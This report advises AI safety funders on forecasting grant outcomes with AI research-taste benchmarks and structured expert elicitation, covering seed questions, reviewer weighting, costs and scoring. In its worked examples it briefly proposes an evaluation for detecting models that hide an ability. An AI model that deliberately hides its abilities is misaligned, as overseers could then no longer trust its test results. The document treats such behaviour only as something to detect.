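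AI models then had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

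Some of the models' errors had clear causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different research questions, which implies it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Applicants could exploit this bias by echoing the wording of a funder's call for proposals, or test drafts on a public model until the forecast improved.

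The human results should also worry a funder. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. The estimate of 77% applies only to pairs for which someone had a clear and confident preference. The researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark doesn't compare anyone's choices with the results of the research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

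*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the research judgement of AI models and human experts by the results of their experiments, and found that the best model did better than the experts. The study used eight machine learning tasks, such as choosing training data, each with a numerical score to improve. The model under test proposed an experiment, a separate AI system wrote the code and ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

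The two benchmarks give such different results partly because a model in *TasteVal* can learn from its mistakes. It can try a mediocre idea, see the score and move on, whereas in *TASTE* it has to choose between two plans without trying either. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the feedback matters by hiding the scores and the scoring method on four tasks. The efficiency of two models fell by half or more, but four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. *TASTE* also defines success as agreement with a researcher, while *TasteVal* defines it as a measured score. A funder has to choose before seeing any results, as in *TASTE*, but wants the kind of success that *TasteVal* measures.

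Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests is closer to forecasting a project. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each one and the scores of earlier experiments in the same series. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Even an ideal forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. But the models gave only single best guesses, so the test doesn't measure their calibration. They also had at least two earlier results to work from, which makes the task more like forecasting the next stage of a funded project than judging a new proposal.

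Other tests use published papers. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* describes TastyBench, which scores models' judgments of research approaches against how quickly the papers gathered citations. Citations measure attention, and a widely cited method may not work. A model may also have learned from its training data which papers became famous.

### Seed questions for AI systems

A funder can also use its own seed questions to test a model, which can answer a thousand of them, whereas an expert might answer ten or twenty. With 20 independent questions, the share of results that fall inside a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 1,000, the margin is about 2 points, so the analyst could detect that a model's 90% intervals contain only 86% of results, and widen them. About ten of the 1,000 results should also exceed a calibrated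 99% quantile, which is enough for a rough check of the far tail.

However, results in AI tend to be correlated. By the formula given earlier, if the correlation between any two seeds were just 0.05, 1,000 seeds would be about as informative as 20 independent ones.

The Classical Model also works poorly with large numbers of seeds, because it gives even a small calibration error a very low score when there are enough seeds to detect it. Suppose 70, 430, 430 and 70 of a model's 1,000 results fall in the four ranges defined by its quantiles. Its 90% intervals contain 86% of results, which is better than most experts manage, but its statistical accuracy is only 0.001. An expert whose 90% intervals miss four results out of ten, two at each end, scores 0.10. If the two were equally informative, the expert would get about 99% of the weight. To weight them fairly, an analyst should score both on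 the same ten seeds and use the model's other answers only to correct its intervals.

Memory is a greater danger, because a model's training data may contain the answers. Suppose a model remembers the results for 80% of the seeds, and its 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time for the rest. In total, its intervals contain

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

of the results. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but on target questions its intervals would miss half the time. It would also look very informative, because it can give extremely narrow intervals for results it remembers.

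The obvious precaution is to test a model only on results that appeared after its training data ends, and to stop it from finding them online, but this doesn't make the test entirely fair. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that a model trained closer to the date of a question has more recent news in its training data, which can make its research more targeted even if it has never seen the outcome. The models it compares have training data ending between June 2025 and May 2026. A model may therefore forecast events just after its training better than the results of a grant that are two years away.

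A funder can try to measure how much of an older paper a model has memorized. A commenter on *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* suggests giving the model only the title and author list and asking for as many details as possible. Giving the same prompt to a model trained before the paper appeared shows how much can be guessed without having seen the paper. If the newer model gets many more details right, the paper is a poor seed.

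Unpublished results are safer seeds, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret. A funder can ask its grantees for results before publication. Unpublished seeds also make tests of people more reliable, since an expert can now ask an AI system to look up a published result in seconds.

Banning AI help on the seed questions solves only part of the problem, because experts may still use AI on the target questions, and their seed scores would then measure how well they perform without it. Allowing AI on both sets of questions makes the test more realistic, but experts who consult the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. A panel of ten may then add little to what the funder could learn by asking the model directly.

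## How could an AI safety funder run an elicitation round?

No AI safety funder seems to have published a complete round in which reviewers forecast the results of proposals, answer seed questions and later learn how they did. But most of the parts exist, and researchers in ecology, medicine and AI risk have published how long their rounds took, how many experts dropped out and what went wrong.

Suppose a funder has eight proposals asking for $100,000 each and can afford four. Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that quantifying uncertainty may not be worth the effort when it has little effect on the decision. The eight should therefore be proposals that staff could imagine either funding or rejecting.

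### Outcomes for three kinds of project

For each proposal, the funder first chooses a numerical outcome that someone can measure by a fixed date. The table gives one example each for an experiment, an evaluation (a test of what AI models can do or tend to do) and a theory project.

| Project | Outcome | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment: retrain a model to be less sycophantic | Percentage reduction in sycophantic answers after 12 months, on a test the researchers haven't seen | Whether the method works on larger models |
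| Evaluation: detect models that hide an ability | Share of 400 pairs of models in which the evaluation rates the model with a hidden ability as more suspicious than the normal one | Whether it also detects hiding that nobody planted |
| Theory: prove when an AI agent would accept being switched off | Median score from 0 to 100 that five outside researchers give the work after 18 months | Most of its long-run influence, and the value of finding that the question was wrong |

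The experiment needs a second outcome, because retraining could eliminate sycophancy by making the model refuse every question. The funder could ask for the probability that the retrained model also loses less than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary questions.

To test the evaluation, an outside team would train 20 models to hide an ability and leave 20 similar models unaltered. Pairing each altered model with each unaltered one gives 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, and guessing would identify the altered model in about 50% of them. The number of correct pairs suits quantile questions better than the number of altered models the evaluation catches, because it has a finer scale. But the 400 pairs come from only 40 models, so luck would still affect the result.

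The theory project loses the most. Its team might try to prove a theorem and instead discover that the usual definition of "accepting" a shutdown makes no sense. A yes-or-no question about the theorem would count that useful discovery as a failure. Judges can give credit for it, but reviewers would then be forecasting the judges' opinions, and safety researchers often disagree about the value of research. Eighteen months is also too soon to see what others build on the work, but if the funder waited five years, the feedback would come too late to be of much use to reviewers.

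For these reasons, the funder should compare theory proposals only with each other. It should decide how much to spend on theory in some other way, because a score of 70 from judges can't be compared with a 15% reduction in sycophancy.

### Ten seed questions

Seed questions have to resemble the questions about the proposals. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people and their answers don't predict how they will do in their own field. They describe a good example from a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, in which nine experts estimated quantities such as the 2006 commercial fish catch before the official figures came out. The target questions asked about the same quantities in 2025, and about what they would have been without the invasive species.

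Hanea and Nane consider predictions in the experts' own field the best seeds. Past results from that field and predictions from a neighbouring one are reasonable substitutes, and past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. A funder can find seed questions in the unpublished results of its past grantees, in replications under way, and in pre-registered experiments.

Each question should pass four tests:

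- It comes from the same field as the proposals and calls for the same kind of judgement, in the same format.
- No reviewer knows the answer. Anyone who worked on or advised the project skips the question.
- Neither a search engine nor an AI system can find the answer.
- The answers don't all depend on one trend, such as faster AI progress than reviewers expected.

The ten questions below are invented examples. Reviewers would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each.

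| | Source | Question | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past grant | By what percentage did retraining reduce a small model's sycophantic answers? | It closely matches the sycophancy proposal |
| 2 | Past grant | By what percentage did filtering the training data reduce a model's false claims about its own abilities? | The method is different, so an advance in retraining wouldn't affect it |
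| 3 | Past grant | What percentage of a method's benefit remained in a model ten times as large? | Many proposals assume that small-scale results will carry over |
| 4 | Past grant | In what percentage of pairs did a test for planted deception pick out the deceptive model? | It matches the evaluation proposal |
| 5 | Replication | By what percentage will an instruction not to be sycophantic reduce sycophancy in a newer model? | The instruction has backfired before, so the answer could be negative |
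| 6 | Replication | What percentage of a published lie detector's reported advantage over guessing will another team reproduce? | It tests how far reviewers discount published claims |
| 7 | Replication | In what percentage of 200 cases will written explanations of a model's internal parts let people predict its behaviour? | Success depends on the quality of the explanations as well as on the model |
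| 8 | Pre-registered experiment | How many more planted bugs per hundred will programmers find with an AI assistant? | It depends partly on how people use the tool |
| 9 | Pre-registered experiment | What percentage of harmful requests will a new filter block when paid attackers have 40 hours to beat it? | Better AI tools could help the attackers and lower the result |
| 10 | Outside panel | What median score will five judges give a finished theory project next month? | It is the only seed that matches the theory proposal |

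*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using the IDEA procedure have accurately predicted which research findings would replicate.

The funder should choose past grants at random instead of picking memorable successes. If it used only projects that did better than a calibrated reviewer's median, that reviewer would get a very low score for statistical accuracy, even though only the choice of questions was at fault. Reviewers should see the original proposals for these grants without names or dates, so that they can't easily distinguish them from new ones.

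Even in a varied set, one unexpected development can cause misses on several seeds. Faster AI progress, for example, might push the number of bugs found above a reviewer's interval and the share of attacks blocked below it. If the correlation between any two seeds were 0.1, ten seeds would count as about five independent ones by the formula given earlier.

In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) describes ten seeds as a compromise, because they reveal only gross differences between experts but don't overburden them. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions, although they base this on experience rather than studies of fatigue. Ten is a reasonable start for a funder, because reviewers who return the following year will answer ten more.

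A new funder may not have enough past results to use as seeds. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends a procedure without seeds for rare-disease trials, partly because so few quantities in that field are known. AI safety research produces results faster than rare-disease trials do, so funders could exchange unpublished results and agree to keep them secret until each round ends.

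### Who answers

Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, but three earlier rounds show that a funder has to invite many more. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, held a workshop on how much AI would help criminals create malware. For the third round, which produced the cyberattack models described earlier, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts.

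| Round | Invited | Agreed | Finished | Finished, as a share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Barrier Reef | 305 | 101 | 58 | 19% |
| AI and malware | 20 | 11 | 7 | 35% |
| AI cyberattack models | 43 | 9 | 9 | 21% |

A funder should therefore expect to send about 30 to 50 invitations to finish with ten reviewers. The list will need to include machine learning researchers, security specialists and experienced forecasters from outside AI safety, because the funder has to exclude people with a stake in the proposals.

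Reputation and confidence are poor guides to who should be on the list. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of each other matched experience and publication records but not performance. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average. The funder should look for people who understand the questions and have different kinds of evidence. It should also record why others decline, because a panel of enthusiasts for one approach could share the same bias.

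### The order of the round

The next table sets out a possible schedule. "Evidence" means that researchers have tested the step, "practice" means that experienced organisers recommend it, and "suggestion" means that nobody seems to have tested it in a round like this.

| Step | When | Time per reviewer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the outcomes and seeds, and ask two outside specialists to check them | Weeks 1–8 | None | Practice |
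| Record the rules for weights, curves and scores | Week 8 | None | Practice |
| Explain quantiles, and give practice questions with answers | Week 9 | 1 hour | Evidence of a modest benefit |
| Collect private estimates for ten seeds and eight proposals in mixed order | Weeks 9–10 | 6 hours | Practice |
| Show anonymous answers and discuss them in two groups | Weeks 11–12 | 2 hours 15 minutes | Evidence |
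| Collect private second estimates | Week 13 | 45 minutes | Evidence |
| Pool the estimates and choose the projects | Week 13 | None | Evidence for the pool; suggestion for the choice |
| Measure the results independently and give reviewers feedback | After 12–18 months | 1 hour | Suggestion |

These times are close to published ones. Jiang and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation. The reef round took five weeks from the opening teleconference to the last answer, including two weeks for first estimates and ten days for discussion by email.

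Outside specialists help catch unclear questions, but they won't catch them all. Agencies that collect the reef data had checked the 14 questions in that study, yet two were still ambiguous. Seven experts finished the malware workshop, but Murray and colleagues had to exclude two of them for misreading the question. The funder could find such problems with little effort by doing a dry run with one or two people who won't be on the panel. It could also ask each reviewer to describe, before answering, a result that would count as a 15% reduction.

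The practice questions should be separate from the seeds, and reviewers shouldn't learn the answers to the seeds until they have given their final estimates. Cooke notes that an expert who saw every true value fall outside their intervals might widen the later ones. If a reviewer did this between the seeds and the proposals, they would get a lower weight for a fault they had already corrected. Mixing the seed and proposal questions also spreads the effects of tiredness across both.

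Reviewers should discuss the seed questions too, because the funder will use their second estimates for the proposals and needs to know how good those are. This also lets the funder compare the accuracy of first and second estimates, since the answers to the seeds are known. Hemming and colleagues did this for the reef and found that discussion improved both individual and group judgements. Sometimes it corrected a simple slip, as when one participant changed a starfish density estimate from 60 to 0.6, writing that 60 had been a mistake (the true value was 0.14).

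Discussion in separate groups shows whether a conclusion depends on who took part. In the malware workshop, one group decided that AI able to solve hard hacking puzzles would greatly help criminals, while the other thought real attacks were too messy for that ability to matter much. For one of the harder puzzles, the first group's final estimates of the chance of success were 55% to 60%, and both members of the second group who answered said 33%. Averaging the two groups' estimates would have hidden the reason for the disagreement, which was the most useful finding. If groups differ this much, the funder should bring them together for further discussion before the second estimates.

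Reviewers may use AI systems if they use them on both seeds and proposals. The funder can also collect a model's forecasts and show them beside the reviewers' anonymous answers, but only after reviewers have made their first estimates, so that the forecasts don't influence those estimates.

### What it costs

Murray and colleagues paid $200 for the two-hour malware workshop, or $100 an hour. They allowed 15 minutes per question and listed the short thinking time as a limitation. The schedule above allows 30 minutes per question, with 20 for the first estimate, 7.5 for discussion and 2.5 for the second estimate. Eighteen questions take nine hours, and training brings the total to ten.

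| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers who finish | 10 × 10 hours × $100 | $10,000 |
| Four who leave early | 4 × up to 10 hours × $100 | Up to $4,000 |
| Coordinator, facilitator and analyst | 200 hours × $75 (assumed) | $15,000 |
| Independent tests of four funded projects | 4 × $2,500 (assumed) | $10,000 |
| Total | | Up to $39,000 |

This is nearly a tenth of the funder's $400,000 grant budget, so the round would have to raise the value of the chosen projects by about a tenth to pay for itself. Nobody has measured whether it would. A funder making smaller grants could leave out the seed questions and weight everyone equally, which would halve the reviewers' time. It could also ask fewer questions. For one cyberattack model, each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates, and Murray and colleagues report that the process took weeks or months of highly skilled people's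 time.

### When to weight reviewers equally

Equal weights should be the default in a first round, because ten seeds can't reliably rank the reviewers.

The funder should keep equal weights if it has fewer than ten usable seeds, if most of them depend on the same trend, or if performance weights show no clear gain on seeds that the analyst held back when setting the weights. The funder should define a clear gain before anyone sees the scores. For example, it could require the performance-weighted distribution to have an average interval score at least 20% better than the equal-weighted one on the held-back seeds. The 20% is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops the funder from choosing whichever method favours the projects it already likes.

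Performance weights can also fail when nobody on the panel is well calibrated. Colson and Cooke found no statistically accurate expert in about a fifth of 33 studies. In such a panel, the Classical Model may give all the weight to the least bad expert. Hanea and Nane conclude that equal weights are much better when every expert scores very poorly.

For the theory proposals, the funder should weight the experts equally, whatever their scores, because nine of the ten seed questions test a different kind of judgement.

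The choice between performance weighting and equal weighting often won't matter. In the Great Lakes study, performance weighting gave all the weight to two of the nine experts, but both methods produced similar median estimates of the damage. The equal-weight 90% intervals were 34% wider on average. The analyst can calculate the results both ways, and if they lead to the same four grants, the funder can use equal weights, which are easier to explain to reviewers.

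The funder could take the middle course suggested earlier and drop the worst performers, such as those who miss on four or more of the ten seed questions, then weight the rest equally. But if more than half the panel fails, the cause may be a shared surprise or general overconfidence, and the funder should keep everyone.

### Choosing between two projects

Suppose the pooled 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the reduction in sycophancy are 10, 15 and 20 for a steady project and 0, 5 and 60 for a risky one. A funder who looked only at the medians, 15 and 5, would choose the steady project.

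Now suppose that AI developers have said they would adopt a method only if it reduces sycophancy by more than 30%. With straight lines between the quantiles, the risky project's chance of this is

0.05 + 0.45 × (60 − 30) / (60 − 5) = 0.295,

or about 30%. The steady project has only a 5% chance of exceeding even 20%. The table shows the chances for three possible thresholds, with an assumed range of −20 to 100 for both projects.

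| Useful result | Steady project (10, 15, 20) | Risky project (0, 5, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction above 10% | 95% | 46% |
| Reduction above 16% | 41% | 41% |
| Reduction above 30% | 4% | 30% |

Even the 4% comes mostly from the assumed range. If the range ended at 21 instead of 100, the steady project would have no chance of a reduction above 30%. The steady project is therefore better if a reduction of 10% is useful, and the risky one is better if only a reduction of at least 30% is useful. Before it sees the forecasts, the funder has to decide which threshold matters.

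The risky project's 30% chance of achieving a reduction above 30% also depends on the curve. Two half-normal curves through the same quantiles put the chance at 23%, and a shifted lognormal puts it at 12%. If a reduction above 30% is worth $1 million to the funder and anything less is worth nothing, the risky project is worth between $120,000 and $295,000, and the steady one at most $44,000. Each costs $100,000, so the funder should choose the risky project under any of these curves. If a reduction above 30% were worth only $500,000, the choice of curve would determine whether the risky project was worth funding. The funder should therefore ask reviewers directly for the chance of a reduction above 30%.

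The funder should also look at each reviewer's answer, because a pooled chance of 30% could mean that all ten reviewers see a 30% chance, or that three are sure the method will work and seven are sure it won't. In the second case, the funder should read the reviewers' reasons before deciding.

Before making its final choice, the funder should shrink the forecasts towards the results of similar past projects. It can also give lower-rated proposals a small chance of funding, for the reasons given earlier.

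### When the grant ends

When the funder awards the grant, it should name the person who will measure each outcome, and that person should be neither the grantee nor a reviewer. For the sycophancy project, the grantee would hand over the retrained model and the independent tester would run the secret test.

Delays and changes are likely even with simple outcomes. After the reef round closed in early April 2016, the first answer arrived in May and the last two in October, because of problems reaching the sites where the data loggers were stored. One of the 14 questions never got an answer, because the method of recording stranded turtles changed during the study. During a year-long AI project, the original model might stop being publicly available or the test might leak. The written criteria should name a substitute test and say when the tester must declare a question void.

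The funder should then send reviewers the scores and calibration counts described earlier. It can send those for the past grants as soon as the round closes, and those for the replications and experiments when they finish. Four funded projects a year are too few to judge a reviewer by, but a reviewer who takes part for three years will have forecast 30 seeds and 12 grants. If grantees agree to delay publication for a few weeks, their results can also serve as seeds for new reviewers in the next round.

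Grantees shouldn't lose future funding because an honest project failed. By the straight-line estimate, the risky project will miss its 30% target about seven times in ten, so a funder who backs three independent projects like it has about a one in three chance that none will succeed. If failure counted against applicants, they would propose the steady project instead, or look for a test on which the risky project appeared to work.

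The funder could make the last instalment of each grant depend on delivery of the model, the data and a clear report, and pay the same amount for a reduction of 0% as for one of 60%. It could still keep a record of applicants' own forecasts. An applicant who gave a 30% chance of success and failed has done nothing wrong, but one who gave 90% chances to five separate milestones and missed four has probably exaggerated.
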